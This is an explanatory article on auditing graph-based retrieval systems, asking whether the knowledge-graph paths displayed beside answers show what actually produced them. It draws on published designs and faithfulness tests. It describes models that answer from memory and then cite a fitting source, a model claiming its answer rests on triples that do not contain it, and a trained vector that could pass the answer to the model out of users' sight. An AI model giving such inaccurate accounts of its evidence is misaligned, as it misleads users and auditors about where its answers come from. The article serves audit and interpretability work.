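# Auditing retrieval-augmented answers: do knowledge-graph paths show what produced them?

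## Knowledge graphs, retrieval and the path shown to the user

Many question-answering systems look facts up in a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between named things, and pass those facts to a language model, which writes the answer. Often the system also displays the facts beside the answer. Suppose a user asks for the nationality of the director of *Kafr Kasem*, a 1975 film about a massacre that took place in Israel in 1956. The system answers "Lebanese" and shows two lines:

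- (Kafr Kasem, director, Borhane Alaouié)
- (Borhane Alaouié, nationality, Lebanese)

Both lines are true, and together they answer the question, but they may not be why the system answered as it did. The screen would look the same whether or not the model used them. The model may have learned Alaouié's nationality in training, in which case it could have written "Lebanese" without any retrieved facts, or it may have used another fact that the system retrieved but did not display.

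El Amrani and Galárraga (2026) use this question in *GraphRAGProv* to demonstrate an unusual system that gets its answer by running a database query, without a language model writing the final text. They point out that in many other designs, the graph only determines what evidence reaches the model. The path then shows the user what the model had available, but not how it arrived at the answer. The running example assumes this more common kind of system.

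### Triples and paths

Each line in the display is a triple: a subject, a relation and an object. Triples link entities, such as the film and its director. In a graph, entities are nodes and relations are labelled edges. A path is a chain of triples that leads from an entity in the question to a candidate answer. The path here has two triples because Alaouié's name is not in the question, so the system has to find the film's director before it can look up where he is from. Researchers call such questions multi-hop.

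Harder questions can need more than one chain of evidence. In their survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Graphs (GraphRAG)*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the example of finding a drug that treats epithelioid sarcoma and also affects the product of the gene EZH2. The evidence is two chains that meet at the drug, so a display with only one of them would leave out half of the reason.

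A triple can itself be an interpretation. When software builds a graph from text, a language model may turn the sentence "Borhane Alaouié is a Lebanese film director" into a triple giving his nationality. As El Amrani and Galárraga note, the relation "nationality" doesn't appear in that sentence, and the model infers it from the adjective and the words "is a". This inference is harmless. But if a triple misrepresents its source, a path that includes it can still match the graph exactly, so checking the path against the graph won't reveal the error.

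### What a language model draws on

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches outside material for a question and gives it to a language model, which writes the answer. The material goes into the prompt, the text the model receives before it starts writing. GraphRAG is RAG in which the material comes from a knowledge graph. It is also the name of a particular Microsoft product.

The prompt is not the only thing the model draws on. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Jelodar, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Graphs, Large Language Models, and Agents*, give the standard formula. For a prompt $C$ and a model with weights $\phi$, the probability of an output $y$ is

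$$P_\phi(y \mid C) = \prod_t P_\phi(y_t \mid C, y_{<t}).$$

So each token depends on the prompt, on what the model has written so far, and on the weights, which are numbers fixed in training. The weights implicitly hold a great deal of factual information, called the model's parametric memory, so a model without retrieval can still write that Berlin is the capital of Germany. Memory and prompt both enter every factor in the formula, so the model never switches from one to the other. It can write the same word, "Lebanese", whether it relied mainly on the prompt or on its memory.

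Peng, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, split the whole process into two factors, which makes it easy to see where a path belongs. Write $q$ for the question, $\mathcal{G}$ for the full graph and $a$ for an answer. Strictly, the probability of $a$ is a sum over every subgraph that the system might retrieve. There are far too many of these, so a real system finds one good subgraph $G^*$ and works with that:

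$$p(a \mid q, \mathcal{G}) \approx p_\phi(a \mid q, G^*)\; p_\theta(G^* \mid q, \mathcal{G}).$$

The right-hand factor is the retriever, with parameters $\theta$, and the left-hand factor is the language model, with parameters $\phi$. A retrieval trace records what the retriever searched and fetched. It contains $G^*$ and perhaps some of the material the retriever did not select. Parametric memory is stored in $\phi$, and the trace contains no information about it.

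Han and colleagues warn that retrieval becomes redundant when the model's internal knowledge already covers the question, and that the two sources can contradict each other. In January 2025 they knew of no work on resolving such conflicts in GraphRAG. Redundancy is the harder problem for someone judging a path shown on a screen. If the model's memory and the graph agree, as they probably do about Alaouié, the answer doesn't show which one produced it, whereas if they contradicted each other, an observer could at least see which one the answer matched.

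### From the question to the display

Systems get from a question to a path in quite different ways, but most follow roughly the same steps, and a log can record only some of what happens at each step.

The system first has to connect the question to the graph by picking out the names in the question and matching each one to a node. "Kafr Kasem" could be the film or the place, and a wrong match would affect every later step. Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *VArify*, describe a working pipeline for food-science questions. Their system compares each name with the entity names in the graph by approximate spelling, keeps the ten best candidates, and uses the top one however poor the match. It stores all ten, so a user can later see the alternatives and switch. However, it keeps no such record for a name it fails to pick out. When asked why spinach is good for gout, the system matched "gout"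 but missed "spinach", and the only sign of the failure was a missing row in a table.

The pipeline also has a language model reword the question before these steps. For example, the model may turn "Is there evidence that honey helps with cough?" into a question about which chemicals in honey are negatively correlated with cough. A path that answers the reworded question well can therefore be a poor answer to the original.

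The system then searches the graph. It might collect everything within two hops of the film's node, which would include the cinematographer, the language (Arabic), the country of production (Syria) and, through the director, his other films and his birthplace, Arnoun in Lebanon. Other systems have a language model write a database query instead. Either way, this step is the easiest to log well, because the query, the nodes visited and the results are ordinary data that a developer can save in full.

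Retrieval usually returns too many triples, since their number can grow exponentially with the number of hops. The system therefore scores triples or paths, often by how closely they resemble the question, drops those with low scores and ranks the rest. A log can hold these scores, but an auditor can't treat a high score as evidence that a triple mattered to the answer, because the system computes the scores before the model starts writing.

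Next the surviving triples have to become text. Some systems paste them into the prompt as bare tuples. Others fill in a template, which for the second triple would give something like "The nationality of Borhane Alaouié is: Lebanese". Wording and order are part of what the model receives, and Han and colleagues cite evidence that models make uneven use of material depending on where in the prompt it stands. For an audit, then, the exact prompt is worth more than the list of triples. It is also a record that many systems will not have. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a draft standard for logging calls to language models, advises against capturing prompts and outputs by default, because they are sensitive and often large. Developers can opt in. They can also opt in to logging the retrieval query and the retrieved documents, for which the standard asks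 at least an identifier and a relevance score. It has no field for what a document contributed to the answer. (By June 2026 OpenTelemetry had moved these conventions to a separate repository, so details may have changed.)

When the model writes the answer, a log that follows the draft standard's recommendations will record the model's name, its sampling settings and the number of input and output tokens. With the opt-in fields, it will also include the full text of the input and output. It won't show how the model got from one to the other. Unlike a prompt, a list of the facts the model relied on can't be saved, because no component of the system produces one.

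In two documented designs, the model can answer all or part of a question without retrieving anything from the graph. The *User Guide* for a GraphRAG software package from Neo4j, a graph database company, warns that if the retriever finds nothing, the model "will return an answer anyway". A developer who wants the system to decline must supply a fallback message. The pipeline of Lee and colleagues is designed to use the model's memory as well as the graph. A language model breaks the question into four to six subquestions and labels each one "Graph" or "LLM". A separate model call, with no access to the graph, answers the "LLM" subquestions from parametric memory, and a last call combines all the answers into one response. The system keeps the labels, so it records more than most logs would, but Lee and colleagues list as a possible failure that the final response conflates information from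 the graph with information from the model.

Last, the system may show the user triples or a chain of them along with the answer. The search function in Neo4j's package returns only the answer unless the developer also asks for the retrieved context. The display might include every triple that went into the prompt, a selection of them, a chain that the model wrote, or a chain that the software looked up after it had the answer. These differ considerably in their value as evidence, and users generally can't tell which kind they are seeing.

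### Three things a path might mean

A user who sees the two triples under "Lebanese" can take them to mean any of the following.

- The system retrieved these facts.
- These facts support the answer.
- These facts produced the answer.

An adequate log shows which facts the system retrieved. To check whether the path supports the answer, a reader needs only to read the two triples and see that "Lebanese" follows, without knowing anything about the system. Whether the facts produced the answer depends on what happened inside the system on this occasion, which can't be determined from the log or from a careful reading of the path.

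In the Kafr Kasem case, the system could have retrieved two triples that support the answer without using them to produce it. A large model's training text very probably included Alaouié's nationality, so the model could have answered from memory after reading "director of Kafr Kasem". It could also have relied on a triple that the display omits, the one that puts his birthplace in Lebanon. Or it could have taken the director's name from the first displayed triple and his nationality from memory, in which case only the first triple helped produce the answer. The user would see the same answer and the same two triples in all three cases.

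A path can also show what produced an answer without supporting it. Suppose the system had retrieved the film's country of production and the model had answered "Syrian" because of it. Displaying that triple would accurately show where the answer came from, but the triple would not support the answer, since a film's country can differ from its director's. This display would still be the right one for anyone investigating the error.

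If an answer is right and the path supports it, whether the path produced the answer seems to matter little to a user who wants to know about one film director and is willing to check the triples. It does matter when someone uses the path to predict what the system will do next. Suppose the graph has the wrong nationality for another director and an editor fixes it, but the model has been answering from memory all along. The correction changes the displayed path but not the answer. The path's causal role also matters when users can't easily check the support themselves. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, a paper on citations of ordinary text documents, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out that sources in law and medicine are complex enough to make this checking difficult. A reader who has difficulty checking relies on the citation as a sign that the system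 consulted the source properly, which is an assumption about how the answer was produced.

### Two meanings of "faithfulness"

Much of the literature would call the Kafr Kasem path "faithful" without checking what produced the answer, because the word has two meanings. In work on retrieval, it usually means that the answer agrees with the retrieved material, as when Lee and colleagues write of an answer that may not be faithful to its retrieved context. In work on interpretability, the study of how models reach their outputs, an explanation is faithful if it reflects the process that actually led to the output. A system can score perfectly on the first measure and badly on the second, so a reported "faithfulness score" means little unless the reader knows which one was measured.

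Wallat and colleagues try to separate the two for text citations. They call a citation faithful if the document was retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal impact on it. These are the same three claims, all required at once. That is a sensible standard for a good citation, but it would disqualify the "Syrian" display above, which names the true source of a wrong answer. Using separate terms avoids this problem. *Support* means that a path, read by itself, backs a statement. *Causal faithfulness* means that an explanation names what the system relied on, whether or not the answer was good. It is harder to say what would show such reliance, since an answer may have two sources that would each have been enough.

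Wallat and colleagues also use the term *post-rationalization* for a failure that a supporting path can hide, in which the model produces an answer from memory and then attaches a source that fits it. In their example, a model is asked for the capital of Germany and given a retrieved document which states that it is Berlin. The answer and citation would be the same whether the model took the answer from the document or from memory.

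Interpretability researchers distinguish faithfulness from *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation is to its reader. Paths through a knowledge graph are very plausible because they are short, each link is a plain statement, and the links come in the order in which a person would reason. Jelodar and colleagues list interpretability among the strengths of GraphRAG and say the model follows explicit relational pathways that it would otherwise have to infer. The pathways are explicit in the prompt, but whether the model follows them has to be tested. A tidy path is not evidence either way, because the two triples about Alaouié would read just as well if the answer had come entirely from memory.

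## How different systems produce a path

How a system is built limits what its path can explain. Anyone can work out those limits from a published description, without running the system, by checking where the path comes from, what the model receives when it writes the answer, and what could influence the answer without appearing in the path.

The best-known designs date from 2023 and 2024. Their developers tested them with models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, so the accuracy figures below are out of date. Researchers still build on the designs in 2026.

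### Following a plan that the model wrote

In *Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023), a language model chooses which relations to follow and the graph supplies the entities. The model first writes a plan, a sequence of relations without entities. For the Kafr Kasem question, a good plan would be "director, then nationality". The software starts at the film's node, follows those relations, and collects every chain of triples that fits. All the chains go into a second prompt, and the same model answers from them. In the experiments, the model wrote three plans per question.

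A plan contains no names, so the model can't insert a remembered answer into a chain. If it plans a route that the graph doesn't have, the search returns nothing. Every retrieved chain therefore exists in the graph and reaches the model. What the model then does with the chains is another matter. Luo and colleagues write the probability of an answer $a$ to a question $q$, given a graph $\mathcal{G}$, as a sum over plans $z$:

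$$P_\theta(a \mid q, \mathcal{G}) = \sum_{z} P_\theta(a \mid q, z, \mathcal{G})\, P_\theta(z \mid q).$$

The right-hand factor represents planning and the left-hand factor represents answering. Both use the same weights $\theta$, so parametric memory can affect the result at either stage.

In one of their published examples, the chains can't explain the model's answer. The question is where to find the home stadium of the team that won the 1946 World Series. The search returned two chains that are identical except for the last node, which is Busch Stadium in one and Roger Dean Stadium in the other. The model correctly answered Busch Stadium and cited the matching chain. Since the relations don't favour either stadium, something else must have determined the choice, perhaps the model's memory or the order of the chains in the prompt.

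The training method used by Luo and colleagues can also teach the model plans that don't support its answers. They trained the model to plan using the shortest paths between the entities in a question and the known answer. A shortest path reaches the right node, but it need not be a reason for the answer. For example, a graph might link a French film to France directly through "country of production", and also through its director's "nationality". If the question asks for the director's nationality, the model would learn to plan the country-of-production path because it is shorter.

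Luo and colleagues claim that the system "generates faithful and interpretable reasoning results". To test faithfulness, they measured how many of the correct answers the retrieved chains contained as the number of plans grew. This measures retrieval, since a chain can contain the right answer whether or not the model uses it. For interpretability, they printed examples of the model's explanations. The model had learned to write these partly from 2,000 sample explanations by ChatGPT, which had received the correct answers along with the paths.

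In one printed example, the question is which time zone Louisiana is in. The model gives the right answer, Central Time, followed by the explanation that Alexandria contains Louisiana, the United States contains Alexandria, and the United States is in the Central Time Zone. The first step is backwards, since Alexandria is a city in Louisiana, and the last is false, since the country has several time zones. The model probably didn't reach the right answer through this argument.

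The accuracy results from Luo and colleagues are more informative. When they withheld the retrieved chains, the system's F1 score, which penalises both wrong and missing answers, fell from 70.81 to 49.69 on WebQSP, a set of questions about facts in the public knowledge graph Freebase. On the harder ComplexWebQuestions, it fell from 56.17 to 33.76. The chains therefore help on average. However, a Llama 2 model of the same size, fine-tuned on the benchmarks' questions and answers but given no graph, got its top answer right on about 74% of WebQSP questions, against 86% for the full system. A model could therefore answer a large share of the questions correctly without any path, and averages can't show whether the system relied on the path for a particular question.

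### Letting the model steer the search

*Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the model more control over the path. It uses beam search, which extends several partial paths at once and keeps only the best few after each step.

1. The model picks out the entities named in the question.
2. The software looks up every relation attached to those entities. The model scores the relations by how much they contribute to the question and keeps the best.
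3. The software looks up the entities that those relations lead to, and the model scores and prunes them too.
4. The model judges whether it now knows enough. If so, it answers. If not, the search continues one hop further.

Sun and colleagues kept three paths at a time and allowed three hops. Answering a question could take up to 22 calls to the model, but the average on ComplexWebQuestions was 14.3.

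In step 3 the model reads the names of the candidate entities. If it already remembers the answer, it can give a high score to whichever branch contains it, and the answer would then partly determine the path. Sun and colleagues also built a variant that picks entities at random, so the model can't do this at that step. In another test they pruned with two ordinary text-matching tools instead of the model, and accuracy on WebQSP fell from 76.2% to 66.3% and 58.7%. The model's judgement evidently affects which paths survive, but the test can't distinguish understanding the question from remembering the answer.

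In step 4, the model is also explicitly told to use its memory. It must judge whether the triples and its own knowledge are together sufficient, and the prompt for the final answer includes the instruction to use "these triples and your own knowledge". Sun and colleagues present this as an advantage because the model can fill gaps in the graph. One example question is about the home state of the team whose fight song is "Renegade". The search identified the team as the Pittsburgh Steelers and stopped there. The model answered Pennsylvania, in a response that opened with "Based on the given knowledge triples", although no triple in the path mentions the state.

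If the search reaches the maximum depth without finding an adequate path, the system has the model answer from memory, using a final prompt that contains the question but none of the triples. Sun and colleagues do not describe any message informing the user of this, so whether a user could tell depends on the interface. If no path appeared beside the answer, a careful user might become suspicious. Displaying the last paths explored would be worse, because the user would see genuine triples next to an answer that the model wrote without them. A developer who had saved the final prompt could check whether it contained any triples.

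Across three benchmarks, Sun and colleagues attribute roughly 20% of Think-on-Graph's correct answers to the model's memory alone and about 7% to a mixture of memory and paths. They attribute the rest to paths but report no test of whether the model would have given those answers without the paths. GPT-4 answered 67.3% of WebQSP questions correctly without a graph and 82.6% with Think-on-Graph, so it probably already knew many of the answers attributed to paths.

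Sun and colleagues write that "Explicit, editable reasoning paths improve the explainability of the reasoning process", and that users can trace an error to a faulty triple and correct it. Their example is a question about the spring training stadium of the baseball team whose mascot is the Phillie Phanatic. The system answered with an outdated name from the graph, Bright House Field. Without the graph, the model answered Spectrum Field, a later name. Sun and colleagues treat this as the current name, but the stadium had become BayCare Ballpark in 2021. The system's answer matched the path rather than the model's answer without the graph, which is fairly good evidence that the path mattered. However, Sun and colleagues illustrate the correction with only this example and don't measure how often such corrections work.

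Sun and colleagues also compared the explored paths with the benchmarks' reference queries. On average, the relations matched completely for 30% of correct answers and did not overlap for 21%. They take the lack of overlap to mean that the system found new routes to the answer. That may be true in some cases, but an answer from memory would produce the same lack of overlap.

### One question, two logs

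Neither team used the Kafr Kasem question, but their published procedures are detailed enough to work out roughly what each system would record. With full logging, Reasoning on Graphs would leave:

- three plans, for example "director, nationality", "director, place of birth" and "country of production";
- the chains that fit them, ending at Lebanese, Arnoun and Syria;
- the prompt containing all three chains, and the answer "Lebanese";
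- an explanation in the model's words, if the developer asked for one.

Think-on-Graph would leave:

- the starting entity, Kafr Kasem;
- the film's relations, the model's scores for them, and the ones it kept, perhaps director, language and country of production;
- the entities these lead to (Borhane Alaouié, Arabic and Syria), again with scores;
- the model's verdict on whether it knows enough;
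- the same records for each further hop;
- the final prompt and the answer.

The Think-on-Graph log is longer and contains more of the model's decisions. If the model judges after one hop that it has enough information, it may answer "Lebanese" with only the director's name and no triple about his nationality. An auditor can see from this gap that the nationality must have come from somewhere else, most likely the model's memory. If the model judges that it needs more information, the search continues and finds the nationality. The final path looks complete, but the auditor can't tell whether the model used it.

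In Reasoning on Graphs, the complete path is likely to be present from the start, and so is the ambiguity about which chain produced the answer. The birthplace chain adds to this ambiguity because the model could have inferred the nationality from the birthplace, Arnoun, even if the interface showed only the nationality chain.

### Turning the subgraph into a vector

G-Retriever gives the model part of its evidence in a form that nobody can read. He, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *G-Retriever*, start by comparing the question with the text of every node and edge. The $k$ best matches receive prizes, with the largest for the closest match, and each edge has a fixed cost $C_e$. An algorithm then looks for the connected subgraph with the highest total prize after costs:

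$$S^* = \underset{S \subseteq \mathcal{G},\; S \text{ connected}}{\arg\max} \; \sum_{n \in V_S} \mathrm{prize}(n) + \sum_{e \in E_S} \mathrm{prize}(e) - |E_S|\, C_e.$$

Here $V_S$ and $E_S$ are the nodes and edges of $S$. Because $S$ has to be connected, it can include nodes with no prize that only join other nodes. On WebQSP, this step reduced the average graph from 1,371 nodes to 18. The result is a small subgraph, and an interface that displays a path has to choose one from it.

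G-Retriever gives the language model the subgraph in two forms. The first is a text list of its nodes and edges. The second is a vector from a graph neural network, which represents each node as a list of numbers and repeatedly updates that list using the lists of neighbouring nodes. G-Retriever averages the final lists over all the nodes and converts the average into a soft prompt, a vector that the language model receives alongside the word vectors but doesn't correspond to any word.

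After two rounds of updates, the numbers for Alaouié would already mix information about the film, his nationality and his birthplace. Kor Sade, Arun and colleagues (2026), in *Ex-GraphRAG*, point out that with standard networks of this kind, no exact formula divides the final vector into contributions from individual nodes. G-Retriever's output therefore shows what the system retrieved but not how the network weighted it. (Kor Sade and colleagues replace the network with one that can be divided up in this way.)

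He and colleagues say they "enhance explainability by returning the retrieved subgraph", but that subgraph may contain triples that the model never received as text. On WebQSP, the text version of the subgraph averaged 610 tokens after retrieval, while their settings list a maximum text length of 512, so the system probably cut off part of the text for many questions.

They also asked the model to list the nodes and edges that supported its answers, and checked 100 responses by hand. Of the nodes it cited, 77% existed in the graph, as did 76% of the edges. Everything cited existed in 62% of the responses, compared with 8% for a baseline that had only the soft prompt. But they checked only for existence, so a cited edge could still be irrelevant to the answer or have played no part in producing it.

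It was long unclear how much the vector contributed. He and colleagues found that removing the graph network lowered accuracy on WebQSP from 70.49% to 54.62%, and removing the text lowered it to 56.96%. They concluded that the vector and the text complement each other. Di Francesco, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Token Collapse Phenomenon in Textual Graph Soft Prompting* that the vectors were almost the same for every question, with cosine similarities between 0.985 and 0.998 (1 means they point in the same direction). In the standard setup, swapping in the vector from another question changed accuracy by less than two points, which was within the noise. A vector learned without access to a graph did as well as the real one, or slightly better. Removing the text lowered accuracy by 19 to 51 points.

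This is mostly good for an auditor, because the readable text appears to carry the graph's content. But when Di Francesco and colleagues set the vector to zero, accuracy fell by 60 to 82 points, so the model depends heavily on an input that has almost nothing to do with the retrieved facts and could never appear in a path. They also developed a training method that makes the vectors differ between questions, and found that such a vector can encode a guess at the answer. A system trained this way could pass the answer to the language model through the vector, which no user can inspect.

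The original design was still in use in 2026. *Knowledge-Graph Based Augmentation versus Retrieval Augmented Generation for Cultural-Related Question Answering* (2026) describes a version that keeps both the text and the vector. In *Towards a Learnable Retriever for Textual Graph Question Answering* (2026), a trained retriever selects nodes, and the system writes them and their edges into the prompt as text. This makes the graph evidence easier to log. But the selected facts don't have to form one connected subgraph, so they may not include a path from the question to the answer.

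### Summaries in place of paths

The original form of Microsoft GraphRAG doesn't produce a path. Edge, Trinh and colleagues designed it for questions about a whole collection of documents, such as what its main themes are (*From Local to Global*, 2024). A language model reads the documents in chunks and extracts entities and relationships, with a short description of each. An algorithm groups closely connected entities into communities, and the model writes a report on each community.

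To answer a question, the system divides the reports into batches. The model writes a partial answer from each batch and rates its helpfulness from 0 to 100. The system discards partial answers that score 0 and adds the others to a final prompt, most helpful first, until the prompt is full. The model then writes the user's answer from the partial answers in that prompt.

The model itself writes the answer's references to numbered reports. Its instructions are to list at most five numbers in a reference and then add "+more", so a reader can't tell from the answer what else a statement was based on. The call that writes the final answer doesn't receive the reports. It copies their numbers from the partial answers it receives. To get back to a source, a reader has to go from the report to the descriptions of entities and relationships, and then to the original chunks.

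Extraction can change a passage's meaning. In an illustration by Edge and colleagues, a passage mentions that the firm Quantum Systems acquired the chipmaker NeoChip in 2016. The description the model is supposed to extract adds that Quantum Systems owned NeoChip until NeoChip went public, which the passage doesn't state. A report could repeat this added claim and correctly cite the relationship it came from.

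Answers here may also draw on parametric memory, because the prompts for both the partial and the final answers instruct the model to "incorporate any relevant general knowledge". The same prompts instruct it to leave out anything without supporting evidence, and it isn't obvious how a model could follow both instructions. Edge and colleagues claim that the system gives more comprehensive and diverse answers than ordinary retrieval, but that is separate from whether the answers can be traced to their sources.

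Microsoft's *Query Engine* documentation calls the procedure above global search, and the current software also offers local, DRIFT and basic search. DRIFT search uses information about communities to turn a query into detailed follow-up questions, according to Microsoft's *DRIFT Search* page. The Kafr Kasem question would suit local search, which combines data from the graph with chunks of the original documents. If one chunk contained the sentence "Borhane Alaouié is a Lebanese film director", the model could take the answer from there. A display of the two triples would then leave out the text that the model had used.

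### Agents that explore with tools

In agentic GraphRAG, the model runs the search itself. Jelodar and colleagues list agents among the main ways of combining graphs with language models in 2026. A typical agent might have tools for finding an entity by name, listing a node's neighbours and running a database query. The model chooses a tool, reads the result and repeats these steps until it decides to answer. Sun and colleagues had already described the model in their Think-on-Graph system as an agent, but that system follows a fixed routine, whereas a newer agent can choose the order of its steps.

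A developer can save every tool call and its result, which gives an exact record of the search but not the reason for each call. A model that remembers Alaouié could skip the film and look him up directly, or run a query just to confirm that he is Lebanese. In the log, this query can be hard to tell from one run by a model that didn't know the answer.

The final prompt can also contain far more than the path. In Think-on-Graph, only the surviving paths reach that prompt, but an agent that works in one long conversation may still have the results of all its earlier tool calls when it writes the answer, including searches that led nowhere. If it looked up the cinematographer and the birthplace before it found the nationality, all those results could influence the answer, even though the display might show only two triples. Unless the developer requires a tool call, the agent can also answer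 from memory without searching.

### What the designs guarantee

The table assumes that the software works as described and that the developer logs everything. The last column lists guarantees that the path exists in the graph, that the model received it, or that a search ran. None of these guarantees that the path is causally faithful to how the model produced the answer.

| Design | Origin of the path | What is hidden | What the design alone guarantees |
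|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on Graphs | The model plans the relations and a graph search fills in the entities | Use of memory; why the model preferred one chain to another | The retrieved chains exist in the graph and were in the prompt |
| Think-on-Graph | The model prunes the search results at every hop | Memory in the pruning, the verdict and the answer; the fallback to memory alone | The triples exist in the graph, but they were in the final prompt only if the model judged them sufficient |
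| G-Retriever | An algorithm selects a connected subgraph, which may contain many paths | The content of the vector; any text cut off at the length limit; use of memory | The subgraph exists in the graph and went into the graph network |
| Microsoft GraphRAG (global search) | No path; the model writes references to reports | Reports behind "+more"; changes of meaning in the summaries; use of memory | The model received reports when it wrote the partial answers; nothing about any single reference |
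| Agent with tools | A selection from the agent's tool calls | The reason for each call; other results still in the prompt; use of memory | The logged calls ran and returned the logged results |

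## When a path counts as a cause of the answer

None of the designs above guarantees that the model used the displayed path. To find out whether it did, an auditor has to change the path and see what happens to the answer. The result is hard to interpret when the model could have answered without the path.

### What the definition requires

Wallat and colleagues require a faithful citation to have been retrieved, to support the statement and to have had a causal effect on it. Causal faithfulness drops the support requirement and strengthens the causal one, so an explanation can't omit other facts that mattered just as much as the ones it names.

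Wallat and colleagues admit that their definition is somewhat abstract, so they add two conditions that any faithful citation must meet. First, if someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either write a different statement or arrive at the same statement in a different way. Second, adding irrelevant documents should not change the citation, as long as the answer stays the same. (They test the second condition by planting phrases from an answer in other documents and checking whether the model then cites those.)

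The first condition explicitly allows the model to fall back on other evidence or on its memory. Suppose the model read Alaouié's nationality in the path. If an auditor deletes the path, the model may remember the nationality and write "Lebanese" again. The citation meets the condition, but the auditor sees no change. A changed answer is good evidence that the path mattered, provided that deleting a similar amount of other material doesn't change the answer too. An unchanged answer is much weaker evidence that the path didn't matter, because the model may have had another source for the same fact.

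### Necessity, sufficiency and completeness

Write $q$ for the question, $G$ for the graph and $\phi$ for the model's weights. The retriever $r$ selects evidence $E$ from the graph, and the model $f$ turns the question and the evidence into an answer $a$:

$$E = r(q, G), \qquad a = f(q, E, \phi).$$

Assume for simplicity that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The displayed path $P$ is part of $E$, and $E \setminus P$ is the rest of the evidence. An auditor can then ask whether the path is

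- *necessary*, meaning that the answer changes without it: $f(q, E \setminus P, \phi) \neq a$;
- *sufficient*, meaning that the answer survives with the path alone: $f(q, P, \phi) = a$;
- *complete*, meaning that removing other evidence never changes the answer: $f(q, E \setminus S, \phi) = a$ for every $S \subseteq E \setminus P$.

A complete path is always sufficient, because $S$ can be all of the other evidence, but a sufficient path may be incomplete. Suppose the prompt also included a second film called *Kafr Kasem*, by an Egyptian director, and a note that the question is about the 1975 film. Removing both additions would leave the answer "Lebanese" unchanged, but removing only the note might change it to "Egyptian". In that case, the two displayed triples would be sufficient but incomplete, because they omit the note that kept the model from making a mistake.

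The terms vary between papers. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, calls necessity "comprehensiveness" and measures it by removing the words that an explanation picks out and recording how far the model's confidence falls. If the model stays confident, the reasoning goes, the explanation must have missed something. In a retrieval system, it could have missed the model's use of its own memory.

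The result also depends on where the auditor makes the change. In *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026) edit the graph $G$ and rerun an agentic GraphRAG system. They delete the entities that the agent cited to test necessity, everything except those entities to test sufficiency, and the entities that it visited but didn't cite to test completeness. This shows how the whole system depends on the graph. But the agent can take a new route when it is rerun, so it may reach the same answer by finding a substitute for what was deleted. Deleting the path from the saved prompt $E$ avoids this and more directly tests what produced the original answer. With an agent, the auditor must also check the model's own notes in that prompt, since they may repeat the deleted fact.

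Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. A third measure, infidelity, which checks whether importance scores predict how the output changes, can conflict with both. Shanklin and colleagues argue that calling an explanation "faithful" doesn't specify what it claims, which comparisons test the claim, or how to combine the results, and that these choices must depend on the intended use. For example, an editor who wants to fix a wrong answer by correcting a triple needs to know how changing that triple affects the answer, while a doctor checking whether a display left out an influential fact needs a test of completeness.

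### The answer with no evidence at all

A path can pass the sufficiency test without contributing anything. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) found an extreme case in a classifier that detects personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. The classifier predicted "no attack" even when the input was empty. Human annotators had highlighted little or nothing in harmless comments, so the explanations for those comments were often empty too. For the comment "makes sense . have a good one .", the human explanation scored 0.971 out of 1 for sufficiency.

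Their remedy is to compare the explanation with an empty input. In the notation used here, with $p$ for the probability that the model gives answer $a$, the corrected score is

$$\frac{p(a \mid q, P) - p(a \mid q, \varnothing)}{p(a \mid q, E) - p(a \mid q, \varnothing)},$$

with values below 0 or above 1 cut off. The denominator is what all the evidence adds to the model's unaided answer, and the numerator is what the path adds by itself.

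Suppose "Lebanese" has a probability of 0.96 with all the evidence and 0.95 with only the path, so the path looks sufficient. If the probability is 0.20 without any evidence, the corrected score is (0.95 − 0.20)/(0.96 − 0.20), or about 0.99, and the path accounts for nearly all of the gain. If the probability is 0.95 without evidence, the corrected score is 0. If it is 0.96, the denominator is 0 and the score is undefined, because the evidence produced no gain.

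Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compute the same fraction using accuracy over many questions instead of probability. For necessity, they divide the accuracy lost by removing the evidence by the same denominator. They compute both on a model not yet trained on the relevant documents, which limits the influence of memory. Terrenzi and colleagues limit it by dropping the 5 of 30 questions that their model answered correctly without retrieval. Both are sensible experimental designs, but neither helps an auditor who has to judge a system's answer about *Kafr Kasem* when the model already knows it.

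### When memory and the graph agree

Suppose the model learned in training that the director of *Kafr Kasem* is Lebanese, and that the two triples would also have been enough to produce this answer without that training. Deleting the path would not change the answer, but the path may still have contributed to the original one. The model may have copied "Lebanese" from the path the first time and relied on its training after the path was deleted.

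This is overdetermination. The table lists the possible cases, assuming that a source adds nothing to the other if it can't give the answer alone. The last column shows how the Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides the credit.

| Would memory alone give "Lebanese"? | Would the path alone? | Answer with the path in the prompt | Answer after deleting the path | Result of the deletion test | Shapley credit: memory, path |
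|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Lebanese | Lebanese | Path not necessary | ½, ½ |
| Yes | No | Lebanese | Lebanese | Path not necessary | 1, 0 |
| No | Yes | Lebanese | Something else | Path necessary | 0, 1 |
| No | No | Something else | Something else | No "Lebanese" to explain | 0, 0 |

If the model could have answered from memory, the deletion test gives the same result whether or not the path could also have produced the answer. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for text: if a retrieved document overlaps with the training data, an answer from memory looks just like an answer from the document.

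To compute the Shapley value, add the sources one at a time, in every possible order, and average what each source adds. Let $v(S)$ be 1 if the sources in $S$ produce "Lebanese" and 0 if they don't. When memory $M$ and the path $P$ would each be enough, the path's credit is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{P\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{M,P\}) - v(\{M\})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-1) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

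Memory gets the other half by the same calculation. The result also follows from two of the rule's axioms, that sources that contribute equally get equal credit and that the credits add up to the total value. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) uses both to set payments for retrieved documents.

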